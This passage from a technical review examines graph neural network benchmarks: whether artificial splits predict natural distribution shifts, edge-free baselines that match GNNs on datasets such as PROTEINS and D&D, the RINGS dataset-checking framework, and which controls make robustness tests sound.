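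Structure changes in natural shifts, though often less neatly than in artificial ones. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* compares the training and test sets of three datasets with realistic splits. In the arXiv network, older papers have had more time to collect citations and so have higher PageRank, which supports using the popularity split to imitate a split by time. Training nodes have lower local clustering coefficients than test nodes in a product network split by sales rank, but higher ones in a protein network split by species. The density split imitates only the protein network's pattern.

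GraphLand offers indirect evidence that edges may be less informative for newer users. The task is to predict how many views each user gets in a social network of artists. LightGBM without graph information does better on later users than on a random sample ($R^2$ of 42.9% against 36.4%), while GCN does worse (54.4% against 61.0%). New users have had less time to make friends, which may explain why the graph helps less.

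Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPD*, found that later compounds in Novartis drug projects also tend to be larger. Their method for imitating this trend has a target increase of 3.1 in the median number of non-hydrogen atoms. In GOOD-HIV's size split, the average falls by almost 16 atoms between training and test. That shift is about five times as large and in the opposite direction, so the split poorly imitates how compound size changes during a drug project.

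### Do artificial splits predict natural shifts?

The best evidence comes from chemistry. Yang, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction*, tested a GNN that passes messages between bonds instead of atoms. They used 19 public datasets and 16 private ones from Amgen, Novartis and BASF. They found that scores on a scaffold split approximated scores on a chronological split well, while scores on a random split did so poorly. Under scaffold splits, models also ranked consistently across the public and private data.

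Landrum and colleagues describe random splits as too optimistic and similarity-based splits, including scaffold splits, as too pessimistic. In their own similarity-based split, the training set contains the molecules with the most close relatives in the dataset, and the test set contains those with the fewest. A real project is an easier test, because chemists design later compounds using what they learned from earlier ones. SIMPD therefore uses a genetic algorithm to improve 500 candidate splits until the training and test sets differ in the way early and late compounds do. The resulting splits generally predicted performance on real time splits better than random or similarity-based ones did. These experiments used random forests, so they don't show that the same holds for GNNs.

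Others consider scaffold splits too easy. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which both random and scaffold splits substantially overestimated practical performance. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the two positions concern different uses. Chemists refining a known series of compounds will mostly apply a model to relatives of its training data, while those searching a new chemical library will not.

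There appears to be no comparable study for size, degree or density splits on graphs. The comparison of PageRank and clustering above covers only how nodes are distributed, not how well models perform. GRL-Safety allows a small check because it splits the arXiv network by both degree and time. OFA loses 14.4 points under the degree split and 9.6 under the temporal split, but results from one model aren't enough to tell whether models would rank the same under both. Researchers could test this properly by running the same models on degree, density and temporal splits of each of GraphLand's ten dated networks, then checking which artificial split best predicts the temporal scores and rankings.

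## Checks on the benchmark datasets themselves

A model that ignores the edges passes every test of edge edits, as GNNGuard's results on Chameleon showed. On some popular datasets such a model is also as accurate as a GNN, so a high score on edited versions of those datasets is poor evidence that a GNN is robust to bad edges. Researchers check for this problem by removing the edges, retraining and seeing whether the score falls.

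### Baselines that ignore the edges

In *On Graph Classification Networks, Datasets and Baselines*, Luzhnica, Day and Liò (2019) found that three simple models, one of them a plain MLP, beat most earlier graph classification methods, sometimes including pooling methods. Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) then ran a larger test of five GNNs on nine datasets in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*. They gave every model the same features and data splits, and the test took more than 47,000 training runs.

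For D&D, NCI1 and PROTEINS, their baseline counts how many nodes of each type a graph contains and passes the counts to a small neural network. For ENZYMES, a dataset of 600 enzymes in six classes, it processes each node separately and adds up the results. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | D&D | PROTEINS | ENZYMES | NCI1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline without edges | 78.4 | 75.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 |
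| DGCNN | 76.6 | 72.9 | 38.9 | 76.4 |
| DiffPool | 75.0 | 73.7 | 59.5 | 76.9 |
| ECC | 72.6 | 72.3 | 29.5 | 76.2 |
| GIN | 75.3 | 73.3 | 59.6 | 80.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 72.9 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 76.0 |

None of the five GNNs beats the baseline on the first three datasets, but all of them beat it on NCI1, by 6 to 10 points. Errica and colleagues also report that a very large version of the baseline reached only about 67% accuracy on NCI1's training data, while GIN reached nearly 100%. However, the smaller baseline scores 69.8% on unseen molecules, so the large one probably trained badly, which weakens this evidence.

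If a GNN only ties with the baseline, either the task doesn't need the edges, or it does and the GNN fails to use them. Errica and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for these datasets, because chemists know that structure affects a molecule's properties. In both cases, the edges don't currently improve the GNN's score, so editing them can't remove any improvement.

The social networks in the study have no node features of their own. When every node has the same feature, the edge-free baseline scores 50.7% on IMDB-B, about chance level. With each node's degree as its feature, it scores 70.8%, close to the best GNN's 71.2%. But a node's degree is a count of its edges, so this version of the baseline uses some edge information. In a test of edge edits, researchers would have to recompute the degrees after each edit, or the features would reveal part of the original graph.

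### A GNN can fail to ignore useless edges

The baseline has a different architecture from the GNNs it beat, which could explain its lead. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, removed this ambiguity by training the same GNN twice, once with the real edges and once with none. Each of its layers computes

$$h_i'=\sigma\Big(W_1h_i+W_2\sum_{j\in N(i)}h_j+b\Big)$$

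so the model can ignore the edges by setting $W_2=0$. (A GCN can't, because it uses the same weights for a node and its neighbours.) Accuracy was still higher without edges, at 74.1% on PROTEINS and 64.1% on ENZYMES. The same happened on a synthetic task with random edges, where the label depends only on the sum of the node features (97.5% against 94.5%).

They trace this to the training algorithm, gradient descent. Take a one-layer linear GNN that adds up its node outputs, and train it on graphs where every node has $r$ neighbours. They prove that if the model fits the training data perfectly, training leads to $w_2=r\,w_1$. The model's output is then proportional to

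$$w_1\cdot\sum_i(1+r\,d_i)\,x_i$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$.

Suppose $r=3$, $w_1=1$, and the correct label is the sign of the sum of the features. In a new graph, node $a$ has the feature 1, node $b$ has −2, all other nodes have 0, and no edge joins $a$ and $b$. While every node has three neighbours, the output is $10\cdot(1-2)=-10$, which has the correct sign. Deleting $b$'s three edges lowers its weight from 10 to 1, and the output becomes $10-2=8$. The prediction flips even though the label doesn't depend on the edges. Edges that are irrelevant to the label can therefore make a GNN look fragile as well as robust.

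### Citation and shopping networks

Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, ran a similar check on seven node-level datasets. They tuned an MLP carefully and compared it with scores from earlier papers. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Network | MLP, earlier paper | MLP, tuned | GCN, earlier papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
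| Amazon Computers | 44.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Coauthor Physics | 88.9 | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| Pubmed | 74.2 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Cora | 61.6 | 69.4 | 81.3 |

On Amazon Computers, tuning alone raised the MLP's score by 38 points and eliminated the GCN's lead. Katsman and colleagues conclude that using the edges helps little on five of the seven datasets. All five are among the eight networks that Bazhenov and colleagues used for their popularity, locality and density splits.

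The Pubmed result is doubtful. Katsman and colleagues collected GNN scores for Pubmed that range from 78.1 to 91.4, so the original papers may have used different amounts of training data. In Gosch, Chen and colleagues' experiments on certificates, the GCN beat the MLP on Pubmed by more than 10 points.

A fairer comparison comes from an experiment in which the researchers tuned both models themselves and varied the number of features. On Amazon Computers, the GCN's lead shrank from over 30 points with 100 features to under 6 with all 767, so the features apparently contain much of the same information as the edges. On Cora, the lead stayed at 15 to 20 points once there were more than 600 features. They recommend Cora as a benchmark for this reason.

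Datasets that don't need their edges remain popular. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers, excluding attack and out-of-distribution experiments. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on Cornell, every other kind of model scores below the best published result for an MLP, which ignores edges. This comparison favours the MLP, because its score is the best from many papers and the other models' scores come from a single paper. Older heterophilous datasets such as Cornell, Texas and Squirrel still appear in 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that use any of five common groups of benchmarks.

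Weak baselines are common too. Of the papers Ritzert analysed, 67.1% include at least one score that is significantly worse than one already published for the same method on the same dataset. Some of these gaps may come from differences in protocol that the automatic extraction missed.

### How RINGS tests a dataset

*No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) turned such checks into a general framework called RINGS, which replaces either the edges or the features of a dataset and leaves the other unchanged. The new edge set can be empty, complete (every pair of nodes linked) or random. The new features can be empty (all zeros), complete (a unique label for each node) or random.

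The first measure, *performance separability*, tests whether models do better on the original dataset than on the altered versions. Coupette and colleagues tuned a GAT, a GCN and a GIN separately on each version of 13 graph-level datasets. They then ran the best model for each version 100 times and tested whether the distributions of scores differed significantly. Because the models train on the altered data, the comparison measures how useful the edges or features are.

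The second measure, *mode complementarity*, needs no labels or training. It compares the distances between nodes according to the edges, $D_S$, with those according to the features, $D_F$, after scaling each so that the largest is 1:

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left|D_S(i,j)-D_F(i,j)\right|$$

On a path $a$–$b$–$c$, with distance counted in steps, the scaled distances are 0.5 for $a$–$b$ and $b$–$c$, and 1 for $a$–$c$. (The main experiments use a distance based on diffusion along the edges.) If the nodes' features are 0, 1 and 2, they give the same scaled distances, so $\gamma=0$ and the features are redundant. If the features are 0, 0 and 1, the scaled distances are 0 for $a$–$b$ and 1 for the other two pairs, so $\gamma=0.33$.

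Coupette and colleagues also score the *diversity* of the edges and of the features separately. Diversity is $1-|1-2\bar d|$, where $\bar d$ is the average scaled distance between nodes. It is low when nearly all nodes are equally far apart or nearly all coincide.

### D&D, step by step

These are the accuracies of the best model on each version of four datasets, in percent:

| Version | D&D | PROTEINS | NCI1 | MUTAG |
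| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 69.1 | 60.3 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| No edges | 67.8 | 60.3 | 56.3 | 73.3 |
| All pairs linked | 74.7 | 62.7 | 68.1 | 81.4 |
| Random edges | 76.7 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 80.1 |
| Unique label for each node | 73.1 | 72.3 | 67.0 | 84.2 |
| Random features | 60.6 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 68.9 |

Always predicting the larger class in D&D would give 59% accuracy. With random features, accuracy is barely higher. Removing the edges lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, which is not a significant difference, and replacing them with random edges raises it by 7.6 points.

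One possible reason is that real edges join only amino acids that are close together, while random edges let three rounds of message passing mix information from the whole protein. This would fit the success of Errica and colleagues' baseline, which scores 78.4% using only the protein's overall composition.

D&D's structural diversity is 0.62 and its feature diversity only 0.13. Coupette and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the graphs but finding a task or features that suit them better. Their advice for all 13 datasets is:

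| Advice | Datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Keep | MolHIV, NCI1, Peptides |
| Realign (change the task or the data model) | AIDS, D&D, MUTAG, Reddit-B, Reddit-M |
| Drop | ENZYMES, PROTEINS, COLLAB, IMDB-B, IMDB-M |

Low diversity is a weak reason to avoid COLLAB, a set of co-author networks, for testing edge edits. Accuracy is 82.7% with the real edges and 75.3% without them, so the edges affect accuracy.

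RINGS can also exaggerate how useful edges are, because its edge-free models perform poorly. Their accuracy on NCI1 is 56.3%, compared with 69.8% for Errica and colleagues' baseline. On PROTEINS, accuracy with the original data is 60.3%, hardly better than always predicting the same class, perhaps because Coupette and colleagues chose the settings by AUROC instead of accuracy. The AUROC scores still support their conclusion about PROTEINS, since they are 78.2 with the real edges and 78.6 without edges.

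### Do poor benchmarks threaten the field?

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that graph learning will lose relevance unless its benchmarks improve. They make four complaints:

- Popular datasets have little practical value. Many contain flat drawings of molecules, although a molecule's three-dimensional shape often determines its properties.
- Researchers turn data into graphs without showing that the edges help. Citations are a natural kind of edge, for example, but a paper's text may predict its subject better.
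- Evaluation is careless, with tiny datasets, inconsistent splits and badly tuned baselines.
- As a result, the field has no foundation model comparable to those for text and images.

To support the second complaint, they trained three GNNs on three molecular datasets, using either the real bonds or a fixed, regular pattern of edges unrelated to chemistry. They report that the unrelated pattern matched or beat the real bonds in five of nine comparisons, but it had the higher average in only three of them. Each average comes from three runs. On the blood-brain barrier dataset, the real bonds were better for all three models, by 2.5 to 8.4 points.

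The evidence on tuning is stronger. On PCQM4Mv2, a large molecular dataset, papers usually cite an error of about 0.12 for the message-passing model GINE and below 0.09 for many graph transformers. A larger, retuned GINE reached 0.0913, or 0.0898 with extra structural features.

The paper discusses one opposing view, that neighbouring fields are thriving. Geometric deep learning, which works with three-dimensional objects, has had major successes in protein structure and materials science. The paper responds that those methods often treat the graph as secondary, and that their success came from real applications and meaningful benchmarks.

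Later work partly addresses the complaints. The *GraphBench* suite by Stoll and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the position paper, adds tasks from chip design, weather forecasting and social networks. Katsman and colleagues' results contradict the suggestion that text alone might be enough for Cora. These experiments can't settle whether the predicted loss of relevance will happen, but they show that several standard datasets are unsuitable for measuring whether a model uses edges well.

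### What the exact generalisation error adds

Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)*, ask which datasets favour which models. They derive a GNN's expected error exactly, where earlier theory mostly gave loose upper bounds. The derivation covers only linear GNNs and relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that the training nodes are representative of the whole graph.

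Their analysis splits the signal behind the labels into separate patterns. Some vary smoothly along the edges and others change sharply between neighbours. Let $\lambda^*$ be the strength of a pattern in the true signal and $\tilde\lambda$ its strength in the model's representation after message passing. The pattern adds to the total error

$$\frac{c\tilde\lambda}{\tilde\lambda+c}+(\lambda^*-\tilde\lambda)\frac{c^2}{(\tilde\lambda+c)^2}$$

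where $c$ is the noise variance divided by the number of training nodes. With $c=0.1$ and $\lambda^*=1$, the error is 0.09 if the model preserves the pattern at full strength, 0.28 if it weakens it to 0.1, and 1 if it removes it entirely. A GCN weakens patterns that change sharply between neighbours, so it usually does best when linked nodes share a label.

The *misalignment score* is the part of the error that comes from patterns the model removes. Ayday and colleagues found low scores for Cora and Citeseer, where a GCN does well. They found a high score for a network of Wikipedia pages, where a model that received the edges and features side by side did better than one that spread the features along the edges. They conclude that most standard benchmarks favour models of the GCN type.

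Some of the low scores may simply be due to the number of features relative to nodes. The score measures how much of the labels a linear combination of the representation's columns cannot reproduce. Citeseer has 3,703 features and only 3,327 nodes, so with all the features the representation could come close to reproducing any labels, aligned or not.

They also built a graph from two separate copies of Cora, with each copy as one class. Every edge then joins nodes of the same class, yet a GCN did no better than guessing when both copies had identical features. Each document has a counterpart in the other class with the same words and neighbourhood, so message passing gives both the same prediction. The example shows that homophily alone doesn't make edges useful.

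Ayday and colleagues tested edge edits by adding edges between nodes of different classes in Cora, following a fixed pattern of which classes link to which. The GCN's accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they added more edges. False edges therefore cause a lasting drop in accuracy only if they don't form a pattern the model can learn.

### The five datasets used most in robustness tests

**Cora** is suitable for testing edge edits because its citations clearly help classification. It is less suitable for feature masking because its features are sparse. A tuned MLP is still a necessary comparison, since one trained on the same documents might match the 73.9% that TopKPool scored in Wang and colleagues' benchmark after random edges were added to Cora.

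NCI1 is the best of the four graph-level datasets, since Errica et al. and Coupette et al. both found that its edges help. With half the bonds deleted, the layers in the pooling benchmark averaged about 65%, while the baseline from Errica et al. scores 69.8% without using any bonds. The two results come from different data splits, but the pooling models might have scored higher by ignoring the bonds that remained.

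PROTEINS is a poor choice for testing robustness to edge edits. The average score of the node-dropping layers barely changed when Wang and colleagues edited the edges, but scores would also stay stable if the edges don't matter, so the result is little evidence of the pooling layers' robustness.

**D&D** has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues used it for size and density splits, where a model could rely on the proteins' composition and make little use of how their parts connect.

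MUTAG is tiny, and models trained on it with random edges did no worse than those trained with the real bonds. Replacing each atom's features with a unique label didn't lower accuracy either, so MUTAG is a weak test of both structural edits and feature masking.

### Controls for a sound test

**A model without edges.** The best control is the same architecture trained on graphs with no edges, alongside a simple MLP. Both need as much tuning as the GNN. If $s_0$ is the best edge-free score, the share of the edges' benefit that survives an edit is

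$$\frac{s_{\text{edited}}-s_0}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_0}$$

Suppose a GNN's score falls from 80% to 76% on each of two datasets. If a model that uses no edges scores 70% on the first dataset, the GNN's lead over it has shrunk from 10 points to 6. If that model scores 79% on the second, the GNN has gone from 1 point ahead to 3 points behind.

One check is to train a model without informative features by giving every node the same value, such as 1. All zeros won't work, because they give the model no useful gradient to learn from. If this model performs as well as the full one, masking features tests very little. For node-level tasks, DeepWalk and Node2vec serve the same purpose.

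Removing both edges and features can also show whether graph size predicts the label in a graph-level task, because a model that sums over nodes can then use only the number of nodes. In Errica and colleagues' experiments, such a model reached 72.1% accuracy on Reddit-B, a two-class dataset of online discussions. Since graph size predicts the label there, splitting the dataset by size would probably change the class proportions too.

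**A constant prediction** is a control that always chooses the most common class when the metric is accuracy, or the training average for regression. In the RINGS experiments on MolHIV, a dataset of possible HIV inhibitors, the best accuracy was between 96.4% and 96.8% on all six versions of the dataset, including the one with random features. Nearly all the molecules are inactive, so a constant prediction would do about as well. The AUROC scores varied much more, from 41 to 78. Researchers should calculate this control separately for each test set, because a sorted or temporal split can change the class proportions.
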